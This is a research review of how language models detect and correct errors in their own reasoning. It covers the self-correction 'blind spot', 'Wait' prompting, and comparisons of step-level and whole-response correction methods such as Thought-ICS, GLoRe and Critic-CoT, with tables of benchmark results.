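A second attempt raised the share of valid questions from 23.0% to 44.1%. About 27% of the failed questions became valid, not much more than the 23.0% that were valid on the first attempt. The result depended on the version of the task. When models had to invent their questions, 17.2% were valid at first and about 13% of the failures were recovered, so the second attempt was no more successful than the first. When they could look for existing trick questions from outside the test, 28.9% were valid at first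 and about 44% of the failures were recovered, so something besides the extra try helped.

When a second attempt failed, it broke the same rule as the first 85.4% of the time. The rate expected by chance was 74.7%, because a few kinds of failure were so common. Simply telling the model to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, while a written explanation of the failure worked somewhat better. In one session, OpenAI's o4-mini considered the right rule but wrongly concluded that a riddle about lily pads, which it called widely shared, was not part of the test. It submitted the riddle again on its second attempt with the same justification.

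The five reasoning models in the study had no advantage over the three other models. Both groups gained about 22 points on average, although the paper's statistical model puts the reasoning models slightly behind. Small differences mean little here, because each model had only eight sessions and the judges agreed only moderately with people. The repeated failures are more informative, and they resemble the fake corrections in Jiang, Dong and colleagues' study.

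### Models released in 2026

Evidence on the newest models is thin. Most of the 2026 studies used models from 2025, and the fullest data on recent ones are Kou and colleagues' counts of how often models write "wait". All four Qwen3.5 base models they tested already used the word before any further training. Further training made the word rarer in the two smaller models and more common in the two larger ones. In one of the larger two, the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 89.6% to 88.2% after this training. Qwen3.8-27B wrote "wait" only 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens and scored 96.4%. These figures do not measure how often any of the models corrected an error.

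Outside researchers usually cannot make even these counts for the strongest commercial systems. Kang and colleagues' method needs the complete reasoning, because it has to find each candidate answer and the text between them. The companies behind the leading closed models generally show users a summary of the reasoning or none at all, and a summary can leave out abandoned steps and rejected answers. Researchers can still compare two answers that such a model submits, as Weatherhead and colleagues did with o3 and o4-mini, but they cannot tell whether a correct first answer came from a flawless solution or from one the model had corrected several times.

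## Why models pass over errors in their own text

When a model writes a wrong step and builds on it, it may lack the knowledge to fix the step, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. A prompt can help only in the second case, because it can't supply missing knowledge. Ordinary output doesn't show which case applies, since the model continues from the error either way. To tell these cases apart, researchers have put known errors into the text and varied who appears to have written them.

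### The same error in two places

Self-Correction Bench, a 2025 test revised in 2026, presents each error in two ways. In one version, the error is in the user's message, and the model writes a reply. In the other, the same error is at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. A model that fixes the error only in the first version had the knowledge to fix it in the second but didn't use it.

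The benchmark has three sets of errors. The first contains 286 trivial ones, such as the answer 3 to 1 + 1. The second contains 1,313 GSM8K solutions that a language model rewrote to include a mistake. The third contains 448 errors from solutions to harder mathematics problems. One of these problems is to find how many ways a committee of five Democrats, five Republicans and one independent can sit around a circular table if each party sits together. The solution gives 60 possible orders within each of the two large parties instead of 120, so its answer is 7,200 instead of 28,800.

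The gap between the two versions is called the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 30% of the time when the error is in its own reply and 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message, its blind spot is 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 62.5%. The average blind spot for 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model from 2025, averaged 41.4% over the three sets.

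The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models. In the last column, the word "Wait" follows the error in the model's reply.

| Errors | In the user's message | In the reply | In the reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Out of every 100 errors on GSM8K, the models failed to fix about 12 wherever they appeared, and fixed about 70 only when they were in the user's message. On the harder problems, they failed to fix 38 in either place and fixed 42 only in the user's message, so missing knowledge explains much more of the failure there. The blind spot is a ratio, so it does not show this difference. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 89% on the harder problems, but it fixed only 18.1% of those errors even when they were in the user's message.

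The two versions differ in where the model starts writing as well as in the apparent author of the error. The model starts a new reply when the error is in the user's message, so it can solve the problem from scratch. When the error is in its own reply, the model is already partway through a solution and can stop if an answer is already there. This difference may explain some of the blind spot.

### Training data, "Wait" and an internal direction

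The benchmark's developers trace the blind spot to fine-tuning data. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so words that introduce a correction almost never appear in ordinary fine-tuning sets. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 pieces of reasoning that included errors and corrections, which reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Accuracy on GSM8K errors in the model's own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, even though more than 98% of the reasoning was not mathematical, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

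The 76.0% slightly overstates the improvement, because the measured blind spot also shrinks when a model gets worse at fixing errors in the user's message. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned model's score for fixing those errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The published blind spot for GSM8K after training is 35%. With the original 65.2% in the formula, it would be 44%, still far below the 97% before training.

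Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B allows a clear comparison because the same weights can run with or without long reasoning. Without it, the model corrected 4.5% of errors in its own reply, averaged over the three sets. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and switching on the reasoning mode raised it to 89.4%, so the model could evidently already fix most of these errors.

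Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results show how often models fix errors but not how often they break correct work. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) shows that adding "Wait" can lower accuracy. It tested models with 9 billion parameters and added the word whenever a response was shorter than 1,024 tokens or had no final answer. This helped a model that earlier fine-tuning had made fragile, but it lowered the accuracy of the intact models by 1.1 to 2.5 points in most cases and by 9.3 in one. Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait" after correct steps and found that it changed no more values than the neutral word "Next". They call that test inconclusive because their program for detecting changes was unreliable. A second model confirmed only 5 of the 50 changes it checked.

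The third piece of evidence comes from the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the benchmark's developers found a direction that distinguishes text in the user's role from text in the model's own. They then shifted the activations towards the user's side while the model was processing an error in its own reply. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. An equally large shift in a random direction left it at 1.9%, and a shift away from the user's side reduced it to zero. The developers found the user-role direction using GSM8K errors, but it also worked on most of the other sets.

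The role a model assigns to a piece of text affects whether it corrects that text, but this explains only part of the blind spot. At that strength, the shift closed a little over a third of Llama's gap between the two versions and less than a fifth of Qwen's. Stronger shifts helped more on some sets but made Llama do worse on the trivial questions. "Wait" barely moves the activations along this direction, so it probably works in another way, perhaps because the word often comes before rechecking in ordinary text.

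### Pointing out an error and fixing it

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested the effect of role more closely. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other versions, they repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted an audit as successful only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

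Llama-3.3-70B did this in none of 30 arithmetic problems when it received only the request for an audit, and in 86.7% when the claim also appeared as a memory entry. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53.3% to 93.3%. To test whether repetition alone explained the effect, the researchers repeated the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, which raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Enclosing the repeated claim in tags with no role raised the rate from 16.7% to 40.0%, and presenting it as a memory entry raised it to 70.0%. Separating the claim from the surrounding text therefore helps, and giving it an outside source helps more.

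Warning Qwen2.5-72B in the prompt that its earlier thoughts might contain errors did not have the same effect, and the model identified the false claim in only 3.3% of cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that a general warning spreads the model's attention over every step, while a separate message gives it one specific claim to reject.

These large changes in what the models pointed out had little effect on their final answers. The models often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one, so an error can remain in the text without making the final answer wrong. The experiment used only problems where the model had failed to correct the claim without an audit, so its rates don't measure how common such failures are.

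### Errors the models made themselves

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from inserted errors. Self-Correction Bench also tested errors that small models had made themselves and failed to correct, presenting them as part of a user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the source of the errors. They should have caught most of them if the blind spot were the main obstacle.

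Llama-3.1-8B, for example, caught 9.9% of 274 of its own errors in mathematics, compared with 65.2% of the errors inserted into GSM8K solutions. Some of its own errors came from olympiad-level problems, but leaving out the two hardest sources of problems raised the share it caught only to 12.4%.

A selection effect probably explains much of the difference. An inserted error is usually in a problem that the model could have solved, so the model knows enough to fix it. A model's own uncorrected errors are mostly in problems it lacks the knowledge to solve, and attributing such an error to someone else doesn't supply that knowledge.

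The developers treat these percentages as lower bounds, because a model that misses an error in one presentation might catch it in another. The tests also covered only three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even so, the results suggest that tests with inserted errors greatly overstate how much unused correction ability a prompt could bring out in ordinary use. The same concern applies to training on inserted errors. Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuned model, for example, was good at repairing another model's programs but not its own.

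### When models recover from altered reasoning

Another experiment seems to contradict the blind spot. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A separate model, Llama-3.1-405B, then changed one detail, such as a number or an operator, and the original model continued from the altered text as if the text were its own. The researchers describe recovery from these changes as robust, even in models with no special training in reasoning.

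On GSM8K, the change lowered the accuracy of the six models other than DeepSeek-R1 by an average of 61.6 percentage points. The three smallest models normally solved about 90% of the problems, but solved only 9% to 12% after the change. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%.

Two models appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison of how often each reached the right answer despite an error in its own text.

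| Model | Self-Correction Bench, GSM8K | Silver and colleagues, GSM8K | Self-Correction Bench, harder mathematics | Silver and colleagues, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.5% | 43.1% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.0% | 41.8% | 15.4% | 54.0% |

The GSM8K results are of similar size, and neither study is consistently more favourable. Silver and colleagues didn't present the altered text as a user's, so a blind spot can't be calculated from their results. But if accuracy on the unaltered problem replaces accuracy with the error in the user's message, the same formula gives 55% for Llama and 56% for Qwen, not far from the benchmark's average of 64.5%. The studies differ more in their conclusions than in their findings, as one emphasises that non-reasoning models recover at all and the other that they recover much less often than they could.

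On the harder problems, models recovered much more often in the perturbation study, possibly because of the type and position of the errors. Many of the study's changes directly contradict the question. In one problem, ice cream comes in cartons of 15 servings, but the altered text gives 20. Mistral's Nemo 12B divided by 15 anyway, without comment, and got the right answer. The changes also come early, when a long solution may have barely started, and some may not affect the result. In the benchmark's committee problem, by contrast, the error has already led to a wrong total, and nothing in the question directly contradicts it.

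Both studies used a language model to compare the final answer with the true one, so a model could be counted as recovering from an error without mentioning it. In another of the altered solutions, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 498, and the question asks for their combined weight. The plus sign was replaced with a minus sign, and Gemma 2 27B completed the line as 125 − 498 = 623, reaching the correct total with a false equation. Chen and colleagues would have counted this as a failure because the model never pointed out the mistake.

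R1's result fits Self-Correction Bench, which found small or even negative blind spots in reasoning models. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models on problems that all nine had solved. They added a wrong step at one of five points in each model's own reasoning and had the model continue eight times. In most cases, most of the eight continuations still reached the right answer on nearly every problem, although the smallest model recovered less well. Adding "Wait" after the wrong step improved results on logic problems by less than one percentage point, because these models already question their reasoning without a prompt.

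Recovery depends partly on writing style. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, the paraphrase kept the content but dropped many expressions of doubt. The reasoning models continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences instead of the usual 15.3%, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including the wrong steps. Silver and colleagues saw something similar in QwQ, an early reasoning model, which solved 66.4% of GSM8K problems after a change to its own opening but only 24.0% when a different model had written the opening.

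Reasoning models do much worse when the inserted error is a whole wrong solution. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted wrong solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model into the reasoning of larger models from the same family, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and accuracy fell sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" recovered some of the loss, but accuracy still reached no more than about half its normal level. Instructing the models to find and correct mistakes made almost no difference.

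This is compatible with the near-complete recovery that von Recum and colleagues report, because the tests differed. They inserted one bad step into a problem the model was known to be able to solve, whereas Yang and colleagues inserted a complete argument for a wrong answer and did not limit the test to problems the model could solve. The models Yang and colleagues tested also had trouble recognising that the solutions were wrong when asked directly, and did much worse at this than at solving the same questions, so their failure looks more like poor detection than unused knowledge.

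### A mathematical explanation

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose that the blind spot appears when errors grow as a model writes. For each token t, a matrix Jₜ describes how a small change in the model's previous internal state alters its current one. The product of these matrices over a passage of T tokens is a matrix F, which describes how an early change affects the final state. The spectral radius of F, ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, applying F repeatedly makes any change die away.

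The paper's central claim is that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. It also claims that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction if and only if

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

where κ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the word disturbs the model's state.

These results assume that the matrices Jₜ are bounded in size, that each state equals the previous state plus an update, and that F has a single largest eigenvalue. A further result, about reinforcement learning, assumes that each training update is limited in size. The assumption that each state equals the previous one plus an update is the doubtful one, because transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, add updates from layer to layer at the same token. The state at a new token starts from the token itself and draws on earlier tokens through attention, so a product of matrices from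 token to token doesn't describe how the model computes.

The argument also assumes that the model can't detect an error that grows, but a larger disturbance could just as well be easier to notice. In the proof of the threshold, the derivation shows that κ must be below (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), but the stated conclusion is that κ must be above that value.

The threshold also fails in the cases it is meant to explain. Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, one of their examples of a model with a blind spot. The formula then gives a threshold of −0.13, so any word should trigger correction. They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous when ρ is 1 or more. To explain why "Wait" works, they use ρ = 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot to remove.

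The paper reports that its predictions match measured blind spots to within 3.2%, but that figure is the error of a line fitted to the measurements. The theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, not its size. The paper also claims to derive Li's hypothesis that stronger models make deeper errors, but it uses "depth" to mean an error's position in the text, whereas Li calls errors deep when they resist correction.

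The paper also concludes that self-correction requires reinforcement learning and that supervised fine-tuning can't produce it, but its proof covers only fine-tuning on error-free examples. Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot shrank by about three-quarters after supervised fine-tuning on 5,306 examples that contained errors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which the paper uses as an example of reinforcement learning, was trained by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Both cases fit the simpler explanation that models seldom correct their own text because their training data contains few examples of self-correction.

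## Changing only the unit of correction

Step-level and response-level methods usually differ in how much text a correction replaces, what triggers it, what information it uses and how much computation it takes. A fair test of the unit of correction would change only the first of these. No study does this completely, but a few come close.

### Training on step or whole-response corrections

Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on two kinds of correction. In the step-level examples, the correction came directly after the wrong step. In the response-level examples, the solution continued to a wrong final answer before the correction began. These examples reused the failed attempts that had shown each step to be wrong. Both sets had the same number of examples, and the loss excluded the wrong text in both. The step-level set left out the written reflections that helped the main S3C-MATH models.

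| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K, vote over 32 | MATH, vote over 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions only | 81.12% | 30.58% | 86.20% | 39.92% |
| With whole-response corrections | 79.98% | 32.22% | 87.26% | 40.60% |
| With step corrections | 81.65% | 32.32% | 88.10% | 41.00% |

Step corrections scored higher in every column, but by small margins. The 0.10-point difference on MATH is five problems out of 5,000, so the gain there was nearly the same with either kind of correction. The difference on GSM8K is 22 problems out of 1,319. Yan and colleagues conclude that step-level correction is more effective, but they compared the two on one model and don't report how much scores vary between training runs.

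The source of the examples mattered at least as much as the unit of correction. The step corrections that Yan and colleagues built around newly generated solutions did no better than whole-response corrections on GSM8K and did more than a point worse on MATH.

### Rewriting everything or only the rest

In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) compared the two units within a single trained model. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on pairs of wrong and right solutions, with a marker in the wrong one. The model rewrites the whole solution if the marker is at the start, and rewrites only from a given step onward if the marker is in front of that step. At test time, a second model scores each step to locate the first error.

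The table shows the share of wrong solutions that each method fixed. SVAMP is the set of simpler word problems.

| Correction | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | SVAMP, 7B | SVAMP, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 20.3% | 28.1% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| From the first error | 21.1% | 28.3% | 11.0% | 23.7% |
| At least one of the two | 28.0% | 41.2% | 19.0% | 37.0% |

The methods tie on GSM8K, and rewriting the whole solution does slightly better on SVAMP, even though the step-level method also receives a predicted location for the error. The scoring model that predicts this location judged 81% of steps correctly for the 13-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. With a scorer that judged 73% correctly, the fix rate fell from 28.3% to 26.2%.

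Keeping the correct steps can also be a disadvantage. Havrilla and colleagues describe a solution whose next step is to divide by a fraction, which the model does badly. Because all the earlier steps are valid, the step-level method has to attempt the division again, while a complete rewrite can avoid it. The step-level method does better when the model makes a simple mistake near the end, because a rewrite would have to get all the earlier steps right again.

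For the larger model on GSM8K, both methods could fix about 15% of the wrong solutions, and each fixed another 13% that the other did not. Havrilla and colleagues call the methods complementary, but any two different attempts would fix partly different problems, so a pair of whole-solution rewrites would be the natural comparison. Using a reward model to choose among the first solution and the two corrections raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. On GSM8K, this beat choosing among three fresh solutions by up to nine points, but on SVAMP, fresh solutions were much more competitive.

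Neither step-level nor whole-solution correction solved the problem of knowing when to revise. When the models revised every solution, including the correct ones, accuracy barely rose, and on GSM8K it fell when the smaller model rewrote whole solutions.

*Re²* (2026) compared continuing from various portions of a wrong response with solving the problem from scratch, and concluded that the quality of early reasoning is crucial to the final answer. It therefore uses reinforcement learning to teach models to abandon an unpromising line of reasoning and restart.

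### Finding the wrong step

To resume from its first error, a model has to know where the error is. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding errors and correcting them as separate skills. Its dataset contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects that people swap. Human annotators marked the first wrong step for four of the kinds, with almost no disagreement, and a program marked it for the fifth.

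The models of the time were poor at finding the first wrong step in a solution. GPT-4, the best of five, identified that step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2 did so in at most 24.7% of cases on its own solutions.

Tyen and colleagues then used the known location of the first error to try to correct PaLM 2's solutions. They deleted the wrong step and everything after it, sampled up to eight replacements to get a different step, and had PaLM 2 finish the solution. As a control, they repeated this with a randomly chosen location.

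| Puzzle | Fix rate, true location | Fix rate, random location | Break rate, true location | Break rate, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Using the true location of the mistake instead of a random one raised the fix rate by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5, so the benefit did not come only from trying again. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because the random choice was sometimes "no mistake", which left the solution unchanged. Even with the true location, some correct answers became wrong, since a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. The experiment did not include restarting from scratch, so it does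 not show whether resuming beats a complete rewrite.

The results are consistent with Li's finding that hints about an error's location made two models worse at repair, because Li's hints were the models' own guesses. Tyen and colleagues simulated error locators of different accuracy and found that, on most of the puzzles, gains exceeded losses once the locator was right about 60% to 70% of the time. They also trained a small model to find errors. It did better than a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles, but its best accuracy was 37.7%.

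When Tyen and colleagues asked models to judge each step instead of the whole solution, the models found more of the mistakes but also reported more mistakes in solutions that had none. Each extra judgment is another chance for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 40% of correct ten-step solutions.

### Returning to the last good step

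More recent work suggests that models are better at finding their own errors when they write in clearly separated steps. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, presents a method called Thought-ICS (iterative correction sampling of thoughts).

1. Ask the model for a single reasoning step, such as an observation, a calculation or a deduction. Add the step to the text and repeat until the model gives an answer.
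2. Check the answer, using either the model's own judgement or an oracle. If the answer passes, stop.
3. Show the model its numbered steps and ask for the first wrong one. If it finds none, stop.
4. Delete that step and everything after it, then go back to stage 1 with the steps that remain.

The loop continues until an answer passes or the method reaches a fixed number of rounds. When the model resumes, it receives only the remaining steps, not the deleted step or its own explanation of the error. The explanation affects the new attempt only by determining where to cut.

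In one example, a third of the particles in a beam reach a detector before decaying when their Lorentz factor, a measure of how much their speed slows their decay, is 20. The model must find the factor at which two-thirds would reach it. It reasons incorrectly about decay in steps 6 to 9 and concludes in step 10 that the factor is about 40. It first identifies step 10 as the error, restarts from step 9, and gets the same wrong answer. It then identifies step 6 as the error, restarts from step 5, and uses the law of exponential decay to get the correct answer, 20 × ln 3 / ln 1.5, or about 54.

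Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense. One set had 40 questions and the others had 100 each. When an oracle judged the answers, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20 to 40 points over ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning.

Part of this increase came before any correction. Writing one step at a time raised the accuracy of first answers by 6.5 points on average, and by far more in some cases. On AIME problems, it raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 21% to 61%, and correction with the oracle then raised it to 72%. Length limits may explain some of the gain from writing in steps. Ordinary solutions had to fit within 2,048 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, while step-by-step solutions could have up to 100 steps of at least 150 tokens each.

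The oracle also makes multiple-choice questions much easier, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 20% to 63% on GPQA, but random guessing among four options would reach 58% after two retries if an oracle signaled when to stop. On AIME, which has no answer options, the same model rose only from 7% to 12%.

Samanta and colleagues measured localisation by asking three stronger models to find the first error in each wrong solution. If the three disagreed, the earliest error any of them named became the reference. A prefix (the steps that remain after the cut) counted as usable if it contained no error by this standard. Thought-ICS produced usable prefixes in 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary reasoning.

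This comparison has some weaknesses. The three stronger models all agreed on only 51% of the solutions, although they were within one step of each other at least 74% of the time. The two versions also set different tasks, since a model could name a step by its number in Thought-ICS but had to quote the faulty passage word for word in ordinary reasoning. Finally, a prefix with no steps counts as usable. In another of the paper's examples, about a table tennis tournament, the model identifies step 1 as the error and solves the whole problem again, which amounts to response-level correction. The larger models usually cut close to the reference step, so complete restarts don't explain their results.

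Resuming from a usable prefix succeeded two to four times as often as resuming from one that still contained the error. The difference was only about five percentage points, which implies that even attempts from a usable prefix succeeded only roughly 7% to 10% of the time. Many of these attempts were on problems the model had already failed several times. Still, at such low rates, much of the total gain must depend on the oracle allowing the model to keep trying.

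### Correcting steps without an oracle

When the model had to judge its own answers, Thought-ICS broke right answers at a higher rate than it fixed wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues tried to improve the judgement by collecting nine verdicts on each answer and combining them under different rules. The last column, calculated from the fix and break rates, gives the initial accuracy above which each rule breaks more answers than it fixes.

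| When the model tries again | Break rate | Fix rate | Break-even initial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single verdict is "wrong" | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
| Any of nine verdicts is "wrong" | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27% |
| Most of nine verdicts are "wrong" | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33% |
| All nine verdicts are "wrong" | 6.0% | 3.5% | 37% |

Stricter rules turned fewer right answers into wrong ones but also fixed fewer wrong answers, and none had a break-even point near the models' average initial accuracy of 52%. Voting on the verdicts can't help much if the model makes the same misjudgement each time.

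Samanta and colleagues had more success by looking at how the loop ended. When it ended because the model approved an answer, the break rate was 2.5% and the fix rate was 6.4%. When the model rejected an answer but then couldn't find a wrong step, the break rate was 51.3%. When the loop ran out of rounds, the break rate was 77.4%. They therefore added a rule that restores the first answer in the last two cases. If the model rejects an answer without finding a fault, the answer was probably right, and if it rejects every attempt, it is probably judging them poorly. The rule needs no extra calls to the model. However, they chose it after seeing these rates, which apparently came from the same questions they used to evaluate it.

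They compared the result with Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues designed Chain-of-Verification to remove false claims from factual answers (*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, 2023). The model writes questions about its draft and answers them. If the draft lists politicians born in New York, the model might ask where Hillary Clinton was born, answer Chicago and drop her from the list. The method checks one claim at a time but rewrites the whole response, so the unit of checking is smaller than the unit of correction.

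Models tend to repeat false claims they can still see, so some versions of the method hide the draft while the model answers its questions. When Llama-65B listed people with a given profession and birthplace, 17% of the names were initially correct. This rose to 29% with the draft visible and to between 32% and 36% with it hidden. Most of the improvement came from deleting names. When the model answered each question separately, the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.79, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

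Separate checks are less suited to mathematics, where a step can be correct on its own but wrong for the problem. On the puppy problem, asking "What is 2 × 365?" would produce the correct answer, 730, without revealing the mistake. Samanta and colleagues also gave this method one round of correction, as its designers intended, while Self-Refine had up to ten.

Thought-ICS with the added rule was more accurate than both other methods for every model except the smallest, but its first answers were also better. The next table, calculated from the published scores, pools all eight models and six tests to separate the effect of correction from the effect of better first answers.

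| Method | First answer | Final answer | Change from correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 46.3% | 47.1% | +0.7 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 46.3% | 46.4% | +0.1 |
| Thought-ICS, single verdict | 52.2% | 51.5% | −0.7 |
| Thought-ICS, restoring doubtful answers | 52.2% | 53.6% | +1.4 |

Thought-ICS finished 6.5 points ahead of Self-Refine, but it already led by 5.9 points before any correction. Almost all of that initial lead came from the two gpt-oss models and Qwen2.5-32B. Correction helped slightly more in Thought-ICS than in Self-Refine, but only with the rule that restores the first answer, and a response-level method could use that rule too.

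Samanta and colleagues also report results for a vote over ten ordinary solutions on five of the tests. Across those five tests combined, the vote beat Thought-ICS with the added rule for five of the eight models. The other three were the models that gained most from writing one step at a time. The two methods used different amounts of computation, so these results don't show which is more efficient.

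### Resuming with a criticism in view

Thought-ICS hides the diagnosis from the model when it resumes. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025) instead trained Llama-3-70B to criticise its solution step by step, explain what is wrong with the first faulty step, and rewrite from there with the criticism visible. If the new version also fails the model's check, the model repeats the process.

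In one problem, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year after expenses, and the question is how many years it will take before the owner starts earning money. The model divides 90 by 7.50 and answers 12. In its critique, it accepts the first two steps, which calculate the yearly profit, and rejects the third because the owner only breaks even after 12 years. The model keeps the first two steps and changes the answer to 13.

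Step-level correction raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3% on GSM8K and from 57.6% to 57.8% on MATH500, where the gain amounts to one problem. Zheng and colleagues also trained a version that gives only an overall verdict on the solution and, in their example, rewrites it from the first step. This version gained more from correction on both tests, rising from 87.7% to 89.7% on GSM8K and from 51.8% to 53.6% on MATH500.

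The version with overall verdicts had more wrong first answers to fix. As a share of each version's wrong first answers, the gain on GSM8K was 19% with step-by-step criticism and 16% with overall verdicts. On MATH500, the gains were 0.5% and 3.7%, respectively. The version with step-by-step criticism had higher final scores because its first answers were better. The two versions also learned from different critiques, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resuming partway through.

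With step-by-step criticism, the model caught more wrong solutions but also flagged more correct ones. On GSM8K, it flagged 58.2% of wrong solutions, compared with 28.9% for overall verdicts. But only 53.3% of the solutions it flagged were wrong, compared with 95.5% of those flagged by overall verdicts. Tyen and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they asked for more verdicts. On MATH500, the first round of corrections lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.4%, and after six more rounds it ended slightly above where it started.

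A mistaken critique can also lead to the right answer. Another of the paper's problems asks for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. Such a sum is a multiple of 3, and step 3 of the model's solution correctly infers that the cube root must also be a multiple of 3. Step 4 then picks 6 as the smallest candidate instead of 3, which leads to 216. The critique approves steps 1 and 2 but rejects step 3, wrongly claiming that a cube can be divisible by 3 when its root is not. The model starts again from step 3, lists the first few cubes and finds the correct answer, 27. Restarting one step early did no harm because steps 1 and 2 were correct and the error in step 4 was still discarded, whereas a restart from step 5 would have kept it.

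Zheng and colleagues also used the critiques to reject solutions instead of repairing them. In a vote among 96 solutions, first discarding those the model judged wrong raised accuracy from 94.8% to 95.4% on GSM8K and from 64.6% to 66.6% on MATH500. The gain was smaller than that from repair on GSM8K but larger on MATH500, and voting used far more computation than correcting a single solution.

### Trigger, information and cost

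Thought-ICS corrects individual steps, but only when the model is prompted. The software divides the reasoning into steps. After the final answer, it prompts the model to check for an error, then to locate it, and cuts the reasoning there. The S3C-MATH models, by contrast, interrupt themselves, and in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, an error signal is one kind of step that the model can write as it reasons. Showing that a model can locate an error when asked does not establish that it would notice the error unprompted.

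A model can also correct a single step using information from outside. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes software that extracts mathematical claims as a model writes them and checks each one while the model continues. If a claim fails, the software keeps the faulty step for the model to refer to, discards everything after it, and adds a sentence such as "Let me redo that step." The model then has to work out the repair. If such a system did better than Self-Refine, the advantage could come from the outside check, the early interruption or the smaller unit.

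Once a model has finished a response, correcting one step often takes no fewer tokens than rewriting the whole response. In Samanta and colleagues' tests, first errors were concentrated in the earlier half of the solutions, so resuming from the error usually means rewriting more than half of the text. The model also has to find the error. One round of criticism and correction in Critic-CoT raised the average length from 177 to 378 tokens on GSM8K and from 297 to 695 on MATH500. Many solutions passed the check and needed no rewriting, but the added text was still longer on average than the first solution, so the model could have written a second solution from scratch in fewer tokens. On the puppy problem, the step-level correction took few tokens because the model stopped before it had written anything that depended on the mistake.

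Samanta and colleagues leave open whether Thought-ICS is genuine self-correction or a structured form of resampling. An experiment could help settle this by having a model resume from the beginning, from a random step, or from the step it blames, with the same oracle and the same number of tokens in each case. Tyen and colleagues made part of this comparison and found that resuming from the true location of the error worked better than resuming from a random one. Samanta and colleagues compared usable and unusable prefixes, but did not include a version that always restarted from the beginning with the oracle's help.
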